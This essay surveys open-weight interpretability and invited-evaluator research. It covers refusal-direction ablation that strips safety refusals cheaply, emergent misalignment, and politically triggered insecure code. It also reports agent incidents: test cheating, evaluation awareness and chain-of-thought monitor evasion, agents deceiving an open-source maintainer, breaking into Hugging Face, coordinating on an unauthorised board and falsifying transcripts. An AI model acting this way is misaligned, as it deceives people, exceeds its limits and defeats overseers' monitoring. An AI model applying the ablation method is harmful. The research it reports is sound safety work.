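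A change in a model's probabilities may also never affect a decision. If the probability of calling a tenant "unreliable" rises from 2.0 to 2.4 percent, the model will still almost always choose another word, and the landlord will see no difference. The same change could matter to a company that uses the probabilities to rank thousands of applicants, because small differences can change the order. How many people a biased model harms therefore depends on how landlords, employers and courts use it, which an auditor can't learn from the model alone.

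## Findings that depended on open model weights

To find the cause of a behaviour such as dialect bias inside a model, researchers need its weights, and for most outsiders that means working with open-weight models. Having the weights lets them:

- read the activations and compare them across prompts, for example between requests the model answers and requests it refuses;
- change the activations while the model runs, to test whether a pattern causes the behaviour or only accompanies it;
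- retrain the model on any data they like and look at what changed inside.

The ability to change activations matters most for explaining a model's behavior. Activations on bomb-making questions will differ from activations on cooking questions in hundreds of ways, most of them unrelated to refusal. A researcher has to change one of these differences to see whether the refusal depends on it.

### The refusal direction

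The best-known finding of this kind is about how chat models refuse requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. One team member worked at Anthropic, which developed none of these models.

For each model, the researchers looked for a direction in its activations that separates requests it should refuse from requests it should answer:

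1. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at every layer, just after the end of the instruction.
2. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Each subtraction gave a candidate direction.
3. They tried out the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that best switched refusal on and off while changing little else.

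Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts produce (5, 5) and (3, 5), which average (4, 5). Two harmless ones produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average (1, 1). The difference between the averages, (3, 4), is the refusal direction. To delete it from an activation, researchers measure how far the activation extends along it and subtract that part. The direction is 5 units long, so one unit of it is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 5) extends 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 units along it, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which does not extend along it. Researchers can also add the direction, which turns the harmless activation (2, 0) into (5, 4), so that it resembles the harmful ones.

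Arditi and colleagues tested both deleting and adding the direction in the real models. Without any change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers deleted the direction at every layer, refusals fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that refusal depends on this direction and that adding it is enough to cause refusal.

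The researchers also built the deletion into the weights, so that the model could never write anything along the refusal direction. For a 70-billion-parameter model this took less than $5 of computing and, unlike fine-tuning, no examples of harmful answers. They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered harmfully:

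| Model | Before the edit | After the edit, with the default system prompt | After the edit, without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edited models still refused most requests when given Llama 2's system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Refusal in those models therefore does not depend only on the direction that the researchers deleted. But anyone with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the last column better reflects what an attacker would get.

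The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes resemble those that models learn to refuse.

Knowing the refusal direction also helped explain a jailbreak. Some nonsense-looking strings, added to the end of a harmful request, get a model to comply. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string almost eliminated the refusal direction from the activations, while a random string of the same length left it strong. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the added string. This was one string in one small model, but a tester with only a chat window could not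 have found the mechanism.

### One direction or several

Later work has kept the practical result but found that the direction identified by the 2024 method is one of many that control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for groups of such directions. In every model they found cones with up to five dimensions, and any positive mixture of a cone's basis directions also worked as a refusal direction.

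Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished between a model's internal sign that a request is harmful and its tendency to refuse. The sign of harmfulness is clearest at the end of the user's instruction, and the tendency to refuse in the formatting tokens that follow. Without those tokens, Llama 3 8B refused 58.9 percent of harmful instructions instead of 96 percent. In a task designed to tell harmfulness and refusal apart, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction had the opposite effect on the reply from pushing them along the refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, points out that a jailbreak can therefore suppress refusal while the internal sign of harmfulness remains. A monitor that reads that sign could catch jailbreaks that the model does not refuse.

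Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for example because a question is incomplete or they can't do what the user asks. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated.

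Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with about the same tradeoff between the two. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Deleting a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, models stopped refusing harmful requests but still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly.

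Refusal may also be weaker when a model acts through software tools than when it chats. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed a refusal direction in increasing amounts. In every model where both kinds of refusal broke down, refusal to use a tool for harm broke down with less removal than refusal in conversation did.

These results contradict the 2024 paper's title more than its experiments. Arditi and colleagues presented their work as proof that such a direction exists, and said that its meaning was unclear and might be closer to "harm" or "danger" than to refusal. Editing a model along one direction takes little compute and still removes most safety refusals from many open models, which is the finding that matters to someone deciding whether to release weights.

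### Emergent misalignment

A model is misaligned when it acts on goals or values that its developer did not intend. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Betley's team discovered this by accident.

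Researchers showed that narrow training had broad effects on GPT-4o without access to its weights, because OpenAI's fine-tuning API let them train the model and read its answers. The API did not let them see what had changed inside the model. They also worked with an open-weight model, the coding version of Qwen2.5 32B, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

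Other external researchers then used open models to reproduce the effect in its simplest form. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of these studies. Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on bad advice. In a 14-billion-parameter model, 40 percent of answers were misaligned while 99 percent were coherent, which rules out the explanation that fine-tuning had simply broken the model. They also produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of extra weights that can push the activations in only one direction.

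Soligo and colleagues used much the same method as the refusal study. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its acceptable ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding the resulting direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models that had been trained differently made them behave better. Turner's team had released its training data and adapters, so other groups could test these claims on the same models.

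### OpenAI's study of GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, could look inside the closed model where the effect first appeared. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set caused broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Broad misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, and in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when they trained it by rewarding wrong answers instead of showing it examples.

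To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations. This second network breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at any one time and many match something a person can recognise. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the harmful fine-tuning, pushed GPT-4o's activations along each one, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

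The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. The team suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. In their account, training can easily make bad advice more likely by strengthening a malicious character, which also brings out that character's other habits.

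Reading activations also gave earlier warning than reading answers. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training examples, misaligned answers appeared only once about 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was incorrect, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5 percent. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests than a version trained on honest solutions. The researchers admit that their task was easier than a real audit, because they already knew what behaviour they were looking for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

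### Is there one misalignment direction?

Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different harmful datasets ended up with very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, suspected that this was because the datasets were alike. All three consisted of people asking for advice, about medicine, money or extreme sports. They repeated the comparison with datasets in other formats, including versions that kept the same content but rewrote the advice as code:

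| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
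| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The similarity held only within one format. When the team took the direction from the Olmo model trained on insecure code and deleted it from the one trained on bad medical advice, misalignment went up. Changing a dataset's format without changing its content cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average.

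Li and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and measured how far each was from the training data in the activations of the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean distance predicted the order perfectly.

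That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers averaged the scores within groups of questions, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. They also relied on GPT-5.4 to score malice, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with a human's. Still, the original models' answers showed almost no such pattern (−0.07), so the fine-tuning must have produced it.

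This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that one feature was active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o, including the one trained on insecure code. Different methods may explain part of the discrepancy. Subtracting averages captures everything that differs between two sets of answers, including topic and style, a limitation that *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) acknowledges for its own direction. A sparse autoencoder can isolate one shared feature. Wang and colleagues also found that the insecure-code model had the most unusual mix of active features. Nobody seems to have run both methods on the same models, so GPT-4o may actually differ from the smaller open models.

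It is also unclear how easily developers can reverse the effect. OpenAI's team reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent with only 35 short training steps on secure code, and to 0.5 percent with the same number on correct health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in its first experiments, but traces most of it to a difference in the length of the example answers. When the lengths were matched, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. OpenAI used a different model and different data, so its result may still hold, but it would be more convincing if someone replicated it with answers of equal length.

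### Political triggers in DeepSeek-R1's code

Open weights also help researchers study a particular model. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security firm CrowdStrike, reports a test of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's app or API, so any bias it found had to come from the model, not from a filter around it.

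The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added phrases to the system prompt that should make no difference to the code, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans. They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model scored the code for security flaws. In 91 percent of 85 sampled answers, it agreed with a human reviewer on whether the code was vulnerable.

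DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is about 43 percent, or about eight percentage points.

The result for each combination of phrases rests on only 250 answers. If the baseline does too, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time, so a few of the 120 combinations would show one by luck. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects but does not describe any correction for testing so many. The better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong all led to less secure code. The Chinese government treats all three as sensitive, so this pattern is unlikely to be chance.

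DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its chain of thought often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. The model ran without an external filter, so the refusals must have come from its weights.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the insecure code. It considers deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause. Training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have given certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. The firm did not test this idea, but a researcher could use the weights to check whether features like the toxic persona become more active when the prompt mentions Tibet.

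### Do the findings hold for closed models?

Most of these experiments used smaller and older models than the ones companies sell, though the best open-weight models are not far behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. Its *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October.

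The general figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The private benchmarks suggested a gap almost twice as large, though the post notes that some hosting companies run open models badly, which would inflate the gap. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, adds that Epoch's index tests models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

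The four-month figure also describes only the strongest open models, which researchers rarely use to study model internals. Joad and colleagues, publishing in 2026, used Llama 3 8B, which Arditi's team had already studied in 2024. The largest model Li and colleagues used had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1's size. Larger models are expensive to run and retrain, and few universities have the hardware. So the evidence about mechanisms comes from models that are often years behind the frontier.

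The evidence that findings carry over from open to closed models is strongest for emergent misalignment, which appears in Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Olmo models and in GPT-4o and o3-mini. In both open and closed models, researchers could cause it by adding a vector to the activations and reduce it by removing that vector. The behaviour was first found in GPT-4o, so work on open models did not predict it there, but OpenAI's team and Soligo's, working independently with different methods on different models, found the same kind of cause.

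The size of the effect is less consistent across models. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested how Turner's publicly released adapters affect models' bias towards harmless tasks when predicting what a user will write. In Llama 3.1 8B, two of the three adapters reversed the bias and the other erased it. In Qwen2.5 14B, the bias shrank to a fraction of its normal size, and in Qwen2.5 32B it shrank only modestly. The largest model changed least, and frontier models might change even less, but three models from two families aren't enough to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

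For refusal, the evidence within open models is fairly good. Arditi and colleagues found the direction in all 13 models they tested, across a fortyfold range of sizes, and the edited Qwen models complied about equally often whether they had 7 or 72 billion parameters. But they warned that their findings might not apply to larger or closed models. Attack prompts that researchers built on open models have also worked on some closed ones, although Arditi and colleagues say it is unclear how well such prompts transfer in general. An attacker couldn't edit a closed model's weights this way without first stealing them.

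Commercial products such as GPT-5.6 Sol add classifiers and account monitoring to the model. Experiments on the weights alone cannot test these protections. This is one reason the success of simple jailbreaks against DeepSeek and Kimi models is a poor guide to how well closed products resist jailbreaks.

Findings about open models still matter to the people who use them. Developers build products on DeepSeek-R1, and anyone can download a Llama or Qwen model and remove its refusals. The experiments are direct evidence about those models, but they suggest what to look for in closed models, which developers have to test themselves or let outsiders examine. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o shows that a developer can check an outside finding on its own closed model, but the company chose which model to examine and what to publish.

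## Capability and behaviour tests by invited evaluators

Developers of closed models have given a few invited evaluators more access than customers get, before some launches and after some accidents. These evaluators have tested safeguards, how much a model could do with its safeguards off, and how it behaved when it worked on its own for hours. Several of their findings depended on the extra access, but a customer with enough time and money could have made some of the others.

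### The 50 percent time horizon

METR ran many of these tests. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. Its best-known measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which defined the 50 percent time horizon: the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

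1. Time skilled people on each task in a large set, mostly software tasks.
2. Have the model attempt the same tasks.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve can take the form 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the horizon and k controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is 10 hours and k is 1, the model would succeed on 67 percent of 5-hour tasks, 50 percent of 10-hour tasks and 20 percent of 40-hour tasks. A 10-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 10 hours or can do everything a person does in a working day.

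METR's time horizon measure is based on the assumption that tasks get harder for a model linearly with the logarithm of the time they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon, especially as evaluators add longer tasks.

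### Why GPT-5.6 Sol had three time horizons

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI released the model to a limited group. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR lists what OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in its training) and a version without safeguards, both through the API;
- the model's raw chain of thought;
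- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding software, for outside testers;
- updated answers to a questionnaire about risk that METR had developed in an earlier pilot.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which complicated METR's evaluation. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

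The estimate of the time horizon then depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An invented example shows how one set of runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of three lengths:

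| Human time | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 80, 30 and 10 percent. Drawing straight lines between those points, with time on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 9 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent at every length, so the horizon is beyond the longest task and can't be estimated from these data. Leaving out the cheating runs gives rates of 80, 60 and 33 percent and a horizon of about 27 hours, but the 33 percent rate is based on only three runs.

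METR considers none of its three estimates a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. The lowest counts every cheating run as a failure, though the model may have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. The highest counts cheating runs as successes, even though the model did not do the work, and lies far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. The middle one excludes cheating runs, which leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so its upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

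*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, going from the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, to the highest, 270 hours, would take about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half. The choice of scoring method therefore made a bigger difference than most upgrades from one model to its successor.

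METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible. Its own measurement could not support this conclusion, which it based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but this outside evaluation of whether the model was dangerous relied partly on the developer's figures.

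### What a customer could have found about GPT-5.6 Sol

Both of METR's examples of cheating left traces in what the model submitted or did. A customer with API access and a set of private tasks could probably have found similar cases by reading through the results, but only after OpenAI released the model to the public.

Access to a model's raw chain of thought lets evaluators find cheating faster and can expose cheating that the answers hide. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR used an AI system to read the model's reasoning, which uncovered many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The reasoning also helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This is hard to judge from answers alone, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an honest one. OpenAI's replies to a checklist of assurances made METR more confident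 in its judgment. It is unknown how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs METR would have missed without the reasoning.

OpenAI told METR about internal incidents that customers could not have learned about, in which the model had concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found the disclosure partly reassuring because OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model closely enough to notice the incidents and had shared what it found. OpenAI had also avoided training the model on its chain of thought, since that could have taught it to hide its intentions. METR argued that these practices would also have revealed more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

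That argument is reasonable for a model that misbehaves openly, but it is weaker as evidence about careful models, because a monitor that catches clumsy cheating may miss subtler cheating. METR also notes that if later models show far less misbehaviour, they may have become safer or they may have learned to evade the monitoring. A standard test before launch cannot distinguish between these explanations, and METR says that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

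### Models that reason about being tested

If a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the result may be too favourable. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness", and it is a particular problem for Apollo Research's tests for scheming, or covert goal-seeking.

In 2024 Apollo focused more on whether models were capable of scheming at all. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that Apollo gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 14 tasks that tested reasoning about itself and about what others believe. In five of them, the model could succeed only by noticing that it had to modify itself or a future copy of itself. GPT-4o answered questions about other people's beliefs well but did much worse when it had to use such reasoning as an agent. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was probably not capable of catastrophic scheming. Apollo used basic agents and made only a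 modest effort to get the best performance out of them, so the result might have understated what the model could do. Anyone could have given GPT-4o similar tasks after its launch, because the tasks mostly required access only to its replies and actions.

By September 2025, when Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of scheming, the models had begun to reason about whether they were being tested. The study found that this reasoning became more common during one training run. The researchers could detect this because they had access to the raw chain of thought and to intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model that OpenAI saved during training. A model may write in its chain of thought that a scenario looks artificial, then give an answer that doesn't show this suspicion.

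Without those checkpoints, an evaluator could measure how often the finished model mentioned being tested but not when in training the habit began. It might have come from the original training text or from a later stage in which the developer rewards successful answers. A developer that knows when the habit appeared can look for the cause and perhaps change the training. Customers can't find out when it appeared, because companies sell access only to finished models.

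METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol also showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Such awareness seems to have grown in later models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, OpenAI also found the newer model better at evading chain-of-thought monitors.

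Counts of how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The blogger notes that GPT-6 Astra already did this. Access to the chain of thought is therefore becoming less informative just as evaluators have begun to rely on it. A model's activations might reveal what its written reasoning leaves out, but outsiders can rarely read the activations of closed models.

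### The UK institute's 122 test runs

While testing the hacking skills of AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found by accident that agents sometimes took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which AI agents try to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models for a total of 122 runs. Agents went beyond the test in ten of those runs, taking 19 such actions in total, some of them aimed at real people and organisations.

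| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

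Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine runs, about one in five, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, which left accounts and instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used. The other five models may also have been less capable, less persistent or luckier.

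AISI's own set-up also contributed to this behaviour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not need to escape from the test environment, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within its scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online. But the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

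It is also unclear whether the agents knew that the people were real, according to AISI's technical report as quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. If an agent took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real, though the risk to the maintainer would have been the same.

Members of the public saw parts of this behaviour. The maintainer rejected the code, and another person suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. But to them, it could have been the work of a human attacker. AISI could trace it to a particular model because it had the complete transcripts, and could calculate how often it occurred because it also had the 112 runs in which nothing similar happened.

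A customer could not have repeated the test exactly. AISI could switch off the classifiers because it was a trusted partner, and it says the models are not sold in the configurations it tested. The classifiers might not have stopped the agents anyway, because they screen for dangerous hacking and some of the agents' actions were closer to ordinary fraud.

AISI discovered the incident on 28 July 2026, three days after the behaviour began, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. No one had been watching the runs live. AISI then searched all 122 transcripts with automated tools and expert readers. AISI was investigating its own test, so this part of the work was not external in the usual sense. It says it plans to have METR review the incident independently, and was still agreeing the scope when it published.

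### What the logs showed after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a larger incident in the same month, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI let METR investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, reports the results. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

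The agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised and that none of them should have been able to use. OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with the raw chain of thought. Each kind of record answered different questions:

- **The message board** showed the scale. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. It also showed that agents assigned work to one another and reached results that none could have reached alone.
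- **The transcripts** showed which models were involved. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **The chain of thought** showed why they did it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test.

The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers, which they had already worked out how to produce. The agents believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had obtained each answer in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had not used such a check. Hugging Face could see the intrusion into its servers but could not have learned of this mistaken belief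 from its records.

The test encouraged cheating. Its designers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require. As in some of AISI's runs, an agent that could not succeed honestly was under strong pressure to try other methods.

The investigators also corrected their first account on later visits. OpenAI had initially selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators mostly saw agents that had taken part in the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. Until then, the investigators had thought that a name in many messages referred to a phase of a project. The name belonged to an agent, whose successor had organised much of the other agents' work.

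To check how complete the larger set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing small pieces, so they estimated that they could read a little over 90 percent of that activity.

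The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false records that showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out because successful tampering would be hard to see.

A bigger weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarise the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. In the version of the report on its website, Redwood Research says that the summarising agents made errors that took the team some time to notice, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The team could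 not rule out that the model had lied to them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents were thinking, although the team checked some of the quoted reasoning by hand.

The team could not tell from the logs how unusual the incident was. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used similar message boards during training since May. The team had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they followed one another's requests, but the team could not investigate this. According to The Decoder, METR had written in a post published before the report that a full investigation should examine whether specific training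 runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address that cause. METR expected this to take weeks or months.

A public user could have found almost none of this. The main model was never on sale, and even the investigators could not send it prompts. A customer might have caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on an impossible task, but could not have seen hundreds of agents coordinating, which depended on OpenAI running tens of thousands of them at the same time.

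### Progress on models that nobody outside can use

METR's longest look inside a company ran from mid-August to late October 2026. Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview staff so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

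The calculation included models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still have believed that the pace was unchanged, apart from one jump with the Mythos models. The post notes that an earlier Anthropic system card estimated the speed-up at about 1.7 times. That figure is within METR's interval, so the unreleased models raised the estimate only modestly.

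The access mattered more for explaining the acceleration, because outsiders can't tell its possible causes apart using only benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. But METR's estimate relied on Anthropic's own version of a public capability index, and its team did not agree on everything.

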